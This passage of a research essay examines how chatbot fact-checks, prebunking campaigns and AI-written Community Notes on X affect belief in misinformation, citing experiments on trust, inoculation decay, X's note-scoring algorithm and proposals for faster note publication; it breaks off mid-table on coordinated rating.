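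In the third of their four experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it talked out of the right one:

| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

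When students received feedback, a chatbot with a bad record lost most of its influence. Without feedback, the chatbot that had been wrong every time was at least as influential as the one that had been right, and the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant. In an earlier experiment, 61% of students adopted the chatbot's answer to a final question they felt unsure about, even after feedback had shown the chatbot to be wrong four times in a row. Jones and colleagues also found that students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

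People who ask a chatbot about a breaking story seldom learn soon afterwards whether the answer was right, so the bottom row of the table is probably the more common situation on a platform. A corrector can be wrong often and keep its readers' trust while leaving them misinformed. The IFCN's fear fits best where mistakes become public, as they did when X users added a note to Grok's answer about Bondi Beach.

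People may also take public mistakes for deliberate deception. When students in the first experiment knew that the chatbot had often been wrong, they thought it about equally likely that it had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Someone had in fact instructed it to do so, but students who could not tell the difference would presumably also suspect a chatbot that had only made errors. This gives some support to Coleman's concern.

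A corrector that loses readers' trust can still reduce belief in false claims. Martel and Rand found that warning labels cut belief in false headlines by nearly 30% overall, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Among people with no trust at all in fact-checkers, the labels still cut belief by 12.9%. On these figures, if a scandal made every reader lose all trust, labels would keep a little over two-fifths of their effect. This is only an indication, because people who have always distrusted fact-checkers may react differently from people who feel let down by them.

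Sources that correct their own mistakes seem to lose little trust. Ransden, Roschke and Gillmor (2023) showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which a news outlet had published something false. When the outlet retracted the story, readers' beliefs became more accurate than when only third parties questioned it. Trust in the outlet fell, but by much less than accuracy rose. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The chatbot itself, a second "expert" chatbot or a web page then corrected the claim. All three corrections changed beliefs equally well. People who saw the chatbot correct itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, against 4.8 in the other two groups. The chatbot made a mistake in every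 group, so the experiment cannot show how much the mistake itself reduced trust.

An operator that fears for its reputation is therefore better off announcing an error before somebody else does than staying silent about it. Ransden and colleagues found that an outlet loses some trust even when it retracts early, so staying silent is still tempting.

### The harm to each reader

When a false claim goes uncorrected, the harm to someone who sees it is the loss of the good a correct verdict would have done. This can be compared with the harm of a false correction using experiments by He and colleagues, in which the same people rated true and false headlines on the same scale. A verdict of "false" lowered trust in a false headline by about 0.8 points and in a true headline by about 1.0 points. Per reader, then, a false correction did about 1.2 times as much harm as a missed one.

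DeVerna and colleagues' results imply a much larger ratio, since false corrections cut belief by 12.8 points and correct ones made no significant difference. The gap between the studies probably comes partly from how believable the false headlines were, because a correction can only remove belief that is already there. If 20% of readers believe a false headline and 60% believe a true one, a label that halves belief in either removes 10 points from the first and 30 from the second. Wrongly labelling the true headline therefore does three times the harm of failing to label the false one. When most readers find a false claim as plausible as real news, the two harms are about equal. The false name in Southport was probably closer to that case than a typical fabricated headline is.

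The implied truth effect hardly changes the comparison between missing and wrong corrections. It makes a missed false claim slightly more credible, but it does the same for a true claim left uncorrected, and a wrong correction removes that gain. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, the two gains were nearly the same size, at 0.009 and 0.012.

Time could change the ratio in either direction. An accurate correction loses about half its effect within a week, and nobody seems to have measured how fast a false one fades. Readers may soon recover from a false correction if reliable outlets keep reporting the true story, which they are more likely to do for a major event than for a local one. But if a false correction damages someone's reputation, the harm may last longer than the news coverage.

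Unlike Community Notes, a chatbot can also make the mistake of telling readers that a false claim is true. In He and colleagues' experiments, this raised trust in the false headline by 0.27 to 0.45 points. A right correction would have lowered trust by about 0.8 points, so the mistake left trust 1.1 to 1.2 points higher than a right correction would have. For someone who asks about a false post, a confident wrong "true" is therefore worse than no answer, and about as harmful as a false correction is to someone who asks about a true post.

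## Whether warning people beforehand removes the need for speed

There is time to check a prebunk before the false claim appears, so if prebunks worked as well as corrections, they would remove most of the conflict between speed and accuracy. Whether they can depends on how much protection they give, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can predict the false claim.

### Techniques and claims

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire introduced in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a weakened example of the misleading argument, and refutes it. Before an election, a message might warn people that some will soon call late-counted votes fake, show a mild version of that claim, and explain why some votes take longer to count.

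The example can illustrate a technique or a particular claim. A technique prebunk teaches people to notice methods such as emotionally manipulative language or a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. A claim prebunk refutes one predicted rumour. Only a claim prebunk is a direct alternative to a fast correction, because both tell readers that a particular statement is false.

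### Learning to spot a technique

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five animated videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. In six online experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post either used the technique or covered the same subject neutrally.

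The videos made people better at telling which posts used the technique, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effect on which posts people said they would share was smaller, at 0.10 to 0.34. The manipulative posts were not always false, so the experiments measured something close to discernment but not identical to it.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, and about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube asked some of them to name the technique used in a single headline, and put the same questions to people who had not seen the advertisements. Across 22,632 answers, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often, just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand was of interest. Every headline used a technique, and one possible answer was that it used none, so someone who had merely become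 more suspicious would also have scored better.

Google and its partners ran a larger campaign before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, reaching more than 120 million YouTube users. YouTube's surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues later tested the three videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026). The effects were significant but small, from about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones. One video dealt with decontextualisation, which is showing genuine material without the context that explains it, as the Los Angeles vote-count screenshot did. Participants identified the technique in only 36% of the posts that used it, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four answers.

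Recognising a technique when a researcher asks about it is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, found that inoculation had little effect in a feed. But McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, tested 2,430 people in the UK on a simulated platform and found that inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than "false" tags did.

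The best attempt to measure real sharing was inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 Twitter accounts with either a 30-second inoculation video or a control video. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first of their two campaigns, 0.47% of tweets with links in both groups pointed to unreliable sites. But only about 7.5% of the targeted accounts could have seen a video, so a useful effect might have gone undetected. They could also get significant results in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they analysed, which is a reason to distrust field studies that report a single, convenient time window.

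### Doubt about true posts

The main criticism of technique prebunking is that it makes people more suspicious but not more accurate. Suppose someone rates the credibility of false headlines at 4 out of 10 and true ones at 7, and after training the ratings fall to 3 and 6. A study that looked only at the false headlines would report a success, although the person is no better at telling the two apart. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games with a method that separates suspicion from accuracy. According to Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false.

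Defenders can point to a wider set of studies. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, found that discernment improved by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. A 2026 meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which used the same kind of method as the critics, also found gains in discrimination. In the European experiments, none of the videos led people to rate neutral posts on the same technique significantly more manipulative.

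Those neutral posts were an easy test, though. One was "Economists explain how recessions occur". A true post from a witness to an attack is likely to sound frightened and angry, and people trained to distrust emotional language would be more inclined to doubt it.

Another reply is that the experiments themselves create some of the scepticism. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that people may become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. But the statement accepts that some prebunking may make ambiguous real news seem slightly less reliable.

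A change of wording may reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues used AI to sort the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. In an experiment with 749 American adults, they briefed some participants on these strategies and reminded them that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Average belief in true claims was about the same with or without a briefing, 5.08 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. The gap between belief in true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with a briefing, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims on topics people found unfamiliar and by 0.04 for claims on familiar ones.

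That pattern suits breaking news, where nobody knows much, but the gain is small and all the false claims in the test were AI-generated. Because the database consists mostly of claims that fact-checkers rated false or misleading, it shows how often false claims appeal to fear or authority, but not how much more often than ordinary true posts do.

The reminder mattered more for software. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, the strategy briefing without the reminder, its belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its belief in false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it got better at telling true claims from false ones. An operator who gives a correction program a list of manipulation techniques to look for, without such a reminder, could make it more likely to publish false corrections.

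### Refuting a predicted claim

Claim prebunks have stronger evidence, mostly from elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested prebunks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The 4,293 registered voters each read an article from the right-wing site Breitbart that promoted one of five election rumours. About half first read a prebunk of the rumour, and the rest first read an article about remote work.

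Belief in the rumour, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who received no prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who did. A smaller difference remained a week later. The prebunks also raised confidence in the national vote count, but that effect disappeared within the week.

The researchers reviewed drafts on one rumour to improve their instructions to the model, then used the same instructions for the other four without editing the results. The unreviewed prebunks worked about as well as the reviewed one. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the prebunks addressed different rumours, and some Breitbart articles were much more persuasive than others. The article about inaccurate voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one. The article about suspicious late changes in vote totals did not raise belief at all, so its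 prebunk had no increase to prevent.

The model had the Breitbart article before it wrote the prebunk, and it drew its facts from a page where the US government's cybersecurity agency answered common election rumours. Readers saw the prebunk before the claim, but the model wrote it after the claim had appeared. The experiment therefore shows that software can write a prebunk quickly when officials have already assembled the evidence, but a platform would still have to wait if nobody had done so. The agency's page has since gone offline, so a model would now need another source.

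Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, compared prebunks with corrections from unlikely allies. Some participants read a prebunk that warned them about false election claims and explained how officials keep elections secure. Others read statements from Republicans who rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud or, in Brazil, mostly from allies of Jair Bolsonaro who accepted the 2022 result. In the United States, 71.8% of the control group said that Joe Biden had definitely or probably won the 2020 election fairly. The figure was 75.4% after the prebunk and 76.1% after the Republican statements. The prebunk's effects lasted somewhat longer, and in Brazil it did better on most measures.

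A third experiment removed the warning and kept the facts. The prebunk significantly improved five of six measures of confidence and beliefs about fraud without the warning, but none with it. Belief in false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to 10.6% without the warning and to 12.3% with it. The two versions differed significantly on only one of the six confidence and fraud measures, so the warning may have done little harm, but it did not help. Fogarty suggests in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled can become more sceptical of the message itself.

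If a claim prebunk works mainly through the facts it gives, it is close to an ordinary correction published early. Per reader, it seems to be no stronger than one published later. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* tested prebunks and debunks on 5,228 people in four EU countries. Both roughly halved the odds that someone would strongly agree with a misleading article's claim, and debunks did slightly better. Similarly, Brashier and colleagues found that tags shown before a headline worked less well than tags shown after it. A prebunk's advantage is that it can reach people who would never have seen the later correction.

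An advance warning has to reach people, and a campaign in Texas suggests how hard that is. The campaign described how officials enforce the laws that protect the state's elections. A survey of about 6,400 voters a month after it began found that most measures of trust had not risen, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Trust in postal voting may have risen slightly.

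### How quickly protection fades

Prebunking a false claim a month early is of little use if people forget the prebunk within a week. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people across five experiments. The table below shows the effects of a text, a game and a video, in standard deviations. The text told people that scientists agree about the causes of climate change, before they read a petition suggesting otherwise. The game, Bad News, had players create fake news using six common techniques. The video was about emotional language.

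| Prebunk | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster at 8–9 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The text lost half its effect in eight days and then faded more slowly. It is less clear how long the videos' effect lasted. According to the paper's discussion, it stopped being significant within two weeks without a booster, but the experiment in the table still found an effect after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues count answering test questions as a booster, so a test straight after the video may have helped people remember it. Earlier research on the same video, cited by Roozenbeek and colleagues in their Twitter study, found that the effect had faded within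 48 hours.

The 0.44 in the last row comes from a booster video that explained the technique again. A booster that only repeated the warning about the threat of misinformation left an effect of 0.26, little more than the effect without a booster. How much people remembered from the prebunk best predicted how long it worked, and in the booster experiments, reminding people of the threat did not make them more motivated to resist misinformation. Like the election experiments, these results suggest that a prebunk should use its few seconds for content.

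### How much time a prebunk buys

Unlike a note, even a weak prebunk acts on every repost from the start. The average Community Note in the data from Slaughter and colleagues came so late that it prevented only 11.6% of reposts. If each post leads to an average of 0.5 further reposts, cutting that average by about 6% is enough to prevent the same share. A prebunk could do this by reaching a third of the audience and making those people about 18% less likely to repost.

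Nobody has measured an effect of that size on a real platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates one for Twitter from the YouTube trial, but it has to assume that sharing falls in proportion to the improvement on a recognition question, and that the effect lasts a month. It also uses the result from the more successful of the two YouTube videos.

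For a claim that is still growing, a prebunk can delay the peak and give checkers more time. While R is above 1, each round of reposting is R times larger than the one before, so

rounds needed to reach N reposts per round = ln N / ln R

If each post leads to two reposts in the next round (R = 2), a single post grows to 10,000 reposts per round in 13.3 rounds. Linegar's prebunks lowered belief by about 10%. If reposting fell by the same proportion and half the audience had seen the prebunk, R would drop by 5%, to 1.9, and the claim would need 14.4 rounds. If a round takes two hours, checkers gain about two hours, a small part of the 18 hours a typical note takes.

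The same 5% cut has more effect on slower claims. At R = 1.2, it delays the same point from 51 rounds to 70, or by nearly 40 hours. At R = 1.05, it brings R just below 1, and the claim dies out. Prebunking therefore helps most with rumours that build up over days and least with those that spread explosively, for which fast correction matters most.

These sums assume that people remember the prebunk. Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, add forgetting to a rumour model in which people are ignorant, prebunked, spreaders or stiflers. Prebunked people are less likely to become spreaders, but they gradually forget and return to the ignorant group. If P is the share of people prebunked when the rumour starts, then

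R = (a × (1 − P) + b × P) / f

Here a is the rate at which a spreader would recruit new spreaders if nobody were prebunked, b is the rate if everybody were, and f is the rate at which spreaders lose interest. In one of the paper's simulations, a is 0.1, b is 0.01 and f is 0.04. With these values, R is 2.5 if nobody is prebunked, 1.67 if 37% of people are, and 1 if two-thirds are.

That looks achievable only because b = 0.01 means that a prebunk makes people 90% less likely to spread the rumour. If it made them 50% less likely, R would still be 1.25 with everybody prebunked, and with a 10% reduction R would be 2.25. On the evidence so far, no campaign could stop a rumour like this, whatever its budget.

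Forgetting further limits the share of people a campaign can keep protected. If a campaign reaches a fraction g of unprotected people per unit of time, and protected people forget at rate h, the protected share settles at g / (g + h). With the paper's values of 0.01 and 0.02, that is a third. When Rai and colleagues raised the forgetting rate to 0.08, the rumour reached nearly as many people as it would have without prebunking. The text prebunk in the table faded at about that rate over its first eight days, if one unit of time is a day and a weaker effect means that fewer people remember. A campaign would then have to reach 16% of unprotected people every day to keep two-thirds of people protected.

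A continuous campaign on that scale is unrealistic for most claims. It is also unnecessary for an event with a known date, such as an election, because the effect of a prebunk shown in the week before has little time to fade.

### Which claims people can see coming

Elections have known dates and attract familiar rumours. One of the articles that Linegar and colleagues used claimed that a large batch of votes for Joe Biden was impossible. The Los Angeles rumour of June 2026 also treated a one-sided batch as proof of fraud, so the same explanation of how counts are reported would have covered both. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* (Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, 2024) found that a message could protect against the related suspicion that slow results are dishonest.

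Health rumours are predictable in a similar way. In the claims Guo and colleagues collected, false claims about health surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, much as political ones peaked around major elections. A health agency about to launch a vaccine can expect claims about the vaccine's safety and prepare the evidence. But it cannot refute in advance a report that a particular person died after a dose, because someone has to find out whether the person died and why.

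Breaking news consists mostly of such particulars, but some of the rules that govern it are known beforehand. Readers who knew that the law stopped police from naming a 17-year-old could have worked out that any name circulating on the evening of the Southport attack was unofficial, though it might still have been right. Carey and colleagues cite research in which corrections about how elections are run worked better than corrections about who won, a reason to think that such background facts are worth teaching.

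Readers could not have worked out from background facts which of two men had disarmed the gunman at Bondi Beach. Somebody had to check that night, after the false article appeared and before Grok repeated it.

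## AI-written Community Notes, which wait for human agreement

Programs have been able to write Community Notes since September 2025, but only human raters can make a note appear under a post. X has sped up the writing of corrections but kept its cautious approval process. A year of data shows how much time this saves.

### From request to display

Anyone who doubts a post on X can request a note on it. X also counts weaker signs of doubt, such as a reply that asks Grok whether the post is true. A contributor, either a person or a program, then writes a short note with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).

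About once an hour, X's algorithm recalculates the scores from these ratings. Laprevotte sets out the calculation, a form of matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The ratings form a table of about 1.5 million raters by 3 million notes, almost all of it blank. The algorithm looks for the values of leniency, viewpoint and helpfulness that best reproduce the existing ratings. Raters who keep disagreeing end up with viewpoints of opposite sign, without anyone labeling them as left-wing or right-wing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports that, in practice, left-leaning raters have negative viewpoints and right-leaning raters have positive ones.

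Suppose two raters have viewpoints of −0.8 and +0.8, and the average and leniency alone predict a rating of 0.5 from each. If the first rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a note viewpoint of −0.6 explains both ratings almost exactly, because it adds 0.48 to the first prediction and subtracts 0.48 from the second. That leaves almost nothing for the note's helpfulness to explain. If both raters give the note 1, no note viewpoint can raise both predictions, so the note's helpfulness has to rise.

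A note must score at least 0.40 for helpfulness, have a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X then holds the note for 30 to 60 minutes before displaying it. Later ratings can still remove it until two weeks after its author proposed it, when its status locks permanently.

### Why a good note waits

The nine neutral ratings that hold back a note with few real ones come from a penalty, which stops the calculation from reading too much into a small sample. If a note's k ratings differ from their predictions by e₁, e₂ and so on, the algorithm in effect chooses the helpfulness h that makes this sum as small as possible:

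(e₁ − h)² + … + (eₖ − h)² + 9h²

Laprevotte's score formula, written out in full, is h = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / (k + 9). The 9 is X's penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60.

A vote in favour can therefore take a note down. Suppose 20 ratings each exceed their prediction by 0.58. The note then scores 11.6 / 29 = 0.40 and just qualifies. If a lenient rater, for whom the algorithm predicts 0.8, now rates the note helpful, that rating exceeds its prediction by only 0.2. The score falls to 11.8 / 30 = 0.39, which is too low to qualify.

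The penalty on viewpoints is only a fifth as large as the penalty on a note's helpfulness score, so the algorithm attributes support to shared politics where it can. Helpful ratings from one side barely raise a note's score until the other side also rates it helpful.

Notes therefore get stuck for two reasons. Some have too few ratings. A note needs about ten in practice, and 54% of the notes still pending in June 2026 had fewer. Others have plenty of ratings, but from one side only. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, counts both kinds among AI-written notes in the seven months to March 2026. About 22,500 of these were pending, and only 7,040 lacked ratings. X's algorithm had blocked the other two-thirds or so because of what the study describes as polarised support. More raters would help the notes that lack ratings but do little for those with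 polarised support.

### How programs write notes

A program has to qualify before raters see its notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Of a program's 50 latest trial notes, at least 95% must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment. A small language model also predicts from the wording how raters will react, and a program fails if too many of its notes score poorly. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

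These tests don't check whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it, but some operators do. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a program that reads the linked page and compares it with the note, because language models often invent links.

After qualifying, a program gets a daily quota based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

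A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, X shows 10.4% and raters reject 9.0%, so the hit rate is the difference, 1.4%. A program with that hit rate could submit about five notes a day.

Programs can write only about posts in feeds that X supplies. The smallest feed holds posts that several users have asked about, while the largest accepts posts on a single hint of doubt:

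| Feed | Posts a day | Median age of a post when it enters the feed | Share of the posts with a displayed human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 604 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 73.4% |

X trades speed for accuracy by waiting for several requests before it shows a post to programs. The resulting list is full of misleading posts, but the typical post on it is ten hours old. The XXL feed delivers posts seven hours sooner, and a tenth of them within nine minutes. It has 57 times as many posts as the Small feed but only three times as many that earned a human note, so such posts are about 19 times rarer in it. A program that works from the XXL feed faces the low base rate that made a 90% accurate checker usually wrong.

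X's own program, the Community Writer, deals with this by discarding almost all the posts it receives. In June 2026 the XXL feed gave it 682,889 posts. A model that predicts which posts will earn a displayed note kept 116,649 of them. The program drafted notes on 76,787, submitted notes on 8,981 and got notes displayed on 946, about one in 720 of the posts in the feed. The model's filtering reduced the feed's coverage of successfully noted posts from 73.4% to 55.8%.

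Two versions of Grok write the drafts, and other models reject weak ones. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares the note with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. A third looks at screenshots, and if a note says that a picture is old, the source has to contain the same picture. If the program passes over a very new post, it tries again after 45 minutes. It can also propose a revised note after one hour and after three hours.

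The Community Writer checks a note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it looks likely to fail. It can do so after only three ratings. This saves raters' time, but a few early raters can get a note deleted before anyone else judges it.

X measured the results from 2 to 29 June 2026. The Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Its notes drew 55% of the views of displayed notes. Where it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Humans wrote the displayed notes on the 30% of noted posts that had no AI proposal. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than it had just before programs joined.

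The growth has also concentrated note-writing among fewer operators. In spring 2026, Indicator described the most productive programs as the work of a few hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself ran the six dominant programs. X says its Community Writer follows the same rules as any other program, and it has published the code. But X also sets the quotas, and it now writes more notes under them than anyone else.

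### Tests from outside X

Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker of MIT ran their own note-writing program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* compares the program's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The program did worse on the simplest measure, with X displaying 13.1% of its notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

Timing explains much of that gap. X gave the program a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were older. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and having fewer ratings tends to lower a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, 0.21 against 0.18. That recalculation left so few ratings that only about 2% of either kind would have reached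 the threshold for display.

On the 0-to-1 scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only 0.01 higher. Higher scores mainly from one side help little in a system that requires agreement across the political spectrum.

R Street's figures seem to contradict the MIT result, but much of the AI advantage they show probably comes from the choice of posts. X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes in R Street's study and 8.9% of the human notes. On political subjects, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%. The study compares all AI notes with all human notes, including the many that people write on posts few others see. Programs write only on posts that users have questioned, which attract more raters. In Li and Bakker's sample, where people and the program wrote about the same posts, the human success rate was 18.0%,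 the same as for AI notes in R Street's study.

### Why the published delays disagree

The figures for how long notes take range from three hours to 26, mostly because researchers start and stop the clock at different moments:

| Delay | From | To | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 hours (medians) | Post | Post reaches an AI writers' feed | X's feeds, June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) |
| 6.0 hours for AI notes, 6.3 for human ones (medians) | Note proposed | First verdict, helpful or not | Notes that got a verdict, to March 2026 (R Street Institute) |
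| 10.4 hours, then 7.2 (medians) | Post | First note, then a verdict | Health posts (*Beyond the Crowd*) |
| 18 hours (median) | Post | Note displayed | Displayed notes, 2022–24 (Chuai and colleagues) |
| 26 hours (mean) | Post | Note displayed | Earlier research that Laprevotte cites |

The six-hour figure leaves out the time before anyone wrote the note, and it covers only the one-fifth of AI notes that got a verdict. The 26-hour figure is a mean, which a few very slow notes can raise. In the R Street data, the median time to a verdict was about six hours, but the mean was 21 to 22 hours.

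Adding medians from different samples gives only a rough total. A post takes about three hours to reach the XXL feed and raters take about six more, so a note written as soon as the post reached the feed would appear about nine hours after the post. From the Small feed, the total would be about 16 hours. Programs can therefore save several hours at the writing stage, but rating takes about as long as it did for human notes, since the difference between 6.0 and 6.3 hours was not statistically significant. Rating got faster for both over the study, from a median of about 7.5 hours to about 5.

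R Street suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. X already does this in part by giving its most successful writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. R Street also suggests letting AI models rate notes, with their ratings counting less than people's. That would be much faster, but a model that searches the same web pages as the writer is likely to repeat the writer's mistakes. On the night of the Bondi Beach attack, an AI rater might have accepted the same fake article that Grok did.

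### What a lower bar would buy

Laprevotte measured what X would gain and lose by deciding sooner. The proposed rule compares a waiting note with notes X has already shown, using four measures for each side of politics: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. It publishes a note that does at least as well on all eight measures as five notes X has shown, provided that no rejected note does as well. The note must also have a minimum amount of support and must still qualify if one more rater on either side strongly opposes it.

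Laprevotte replayed the ratings on 857,256 notes, written between November 2025 and August 2026, in the order they arrived. X had published 91,670 of these notes. The rule would have published 105,019, including 35,945 that X had not, but it would have left out 22,596 that X had published. For notes published by both, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours earlier, after allowing for X's processing time and hold.

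To judge quality, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These people are less likely than ordinary raters to have sought out a post because they cared about it. Of their ratings that were clearly for or against a note, 85.8% were "helpful" for the rule's additions and 90.8% for X's own publications. Other settings of the rule give other prices:

| Setting | Extra notes | "Helpful" share | Median lead over X |
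|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for an extra opposing rating | 139,019 | 82.7% | 3.3 hours |
| Beats one earlier note | 64,296 | 84.5% | 1.7 hours |
| Beats five earlier notes (the proposed rule) | 35,945 | 85.8% | 0.9 hours |
| Beats 50 earlier notes | 13,632 | 86.2% | None |
| Allowance for two extra opposing ratings | 8,588 | 85.0% | 0.5 hours behind |

Most of the speed gain comes from dropping the allowance for an opposing rating, which saves 2.4 hours and lowers quality by about three percentage points. Requiring more earlier notes improves quality by almost nothing.

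The proposed rule scores five points below X because it decides early. When Laprevotte applied the same rule to the ratings available at the two-week lock, it added 22,351 notes, which scored 91.0%, level with X's. About a third of the notes it had added before the lock no longer qualified by then, and those scored 82.6%. X could publish early and withdraw the failures later, as it already does with its own notes, though some readers would miss the withdrawal.

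Loosening X's existing algorithm does worse than Laprevotte's rule, with one exception. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 adds about as many notes as Laprevotte's rule, at 83.8%, and cutting the helpfulness penalty by two-thirds adds about as many at 81.3%. The exception is a second scoring model that X introduced in late 2025 for notes with fewer ratings. With a lower threshold, the notes only this model added scored about two points higher than the notes only Laprevotte's rule added. All three comparisons rely on reconstructions of X's software, which reproduce its decisions only moderately well.

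If X added the 35,945 notes to its own, it would show 39% more notes, and the average "helpful" share would fall only from 90.8% to about 89.4%. The rule would do more good by publishing notes that otherwise never appear than by saving 0.9 hours. Judging by the share of reposts still to come after notes of different ages, a note delayed by an hour misses roughly two percentage points of a post's reposts, and a note prevents about half of the reposts it does reach. However, a replay cannot show how raters would have responded if X had displayed the notes sooner.

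### Notes that never appear

X shows far more notes than it did a year ago, but it still doesn't flag most false election claims. NewsGuard put X's failure rate for the US midterms at 93.1%. Only 13 posts carried notes, according to The Straits Times, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that the percentage refers to posts, and that posts spreading 23 of 27 falsehoods went unflagged.

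Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found no accurate note on 74% of 283 misleading election posts, according to Fortune (2024). The figures suggest that a large increase in AI-written notes has not solved the problem for elections, but they do not prove that coverage fell, because the two groups chose their posts separately.

DiResta's experience helps explain why. She built a program that looks for requests about US elections, gathers evidence and drafts notes, which she approves before submission. The program can draft a note in moments, but it has to wait for sources it can read. State and local government websites often block automated visitors. An official may have answered a rumour on Facebook, where a person can read the reply but the program cannot, so it has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the answer elsewhere. On election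 day, officials are too busy running the election to answer every video.

Getting agreement is harder still, as the accurate notes on the Los Angeles vote count showed. Under X's quota rules, a note that divides raters counts against a program's hit rate once the note has ten ratings. If the hit rate falls below 5%, the program loses access to every feed except the smallest, where the typical post is ten hours old, and can submit at most about 15 notes a day. A program that writes accurate notes on subjects that divide raters would therefore get posts later and correct fewer of them. The Community Writer's filters, which predict approval, probably steer it away from these subjects too.

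Organised groups can also block a note. Laprevotte simulated established accounts that all rate the same note on purpose, using a reconstruction of X's main algorithm:

| Accounts acting together | Displayed notes they could remove | Waiting notes they could get displayed |
|---|---|---|
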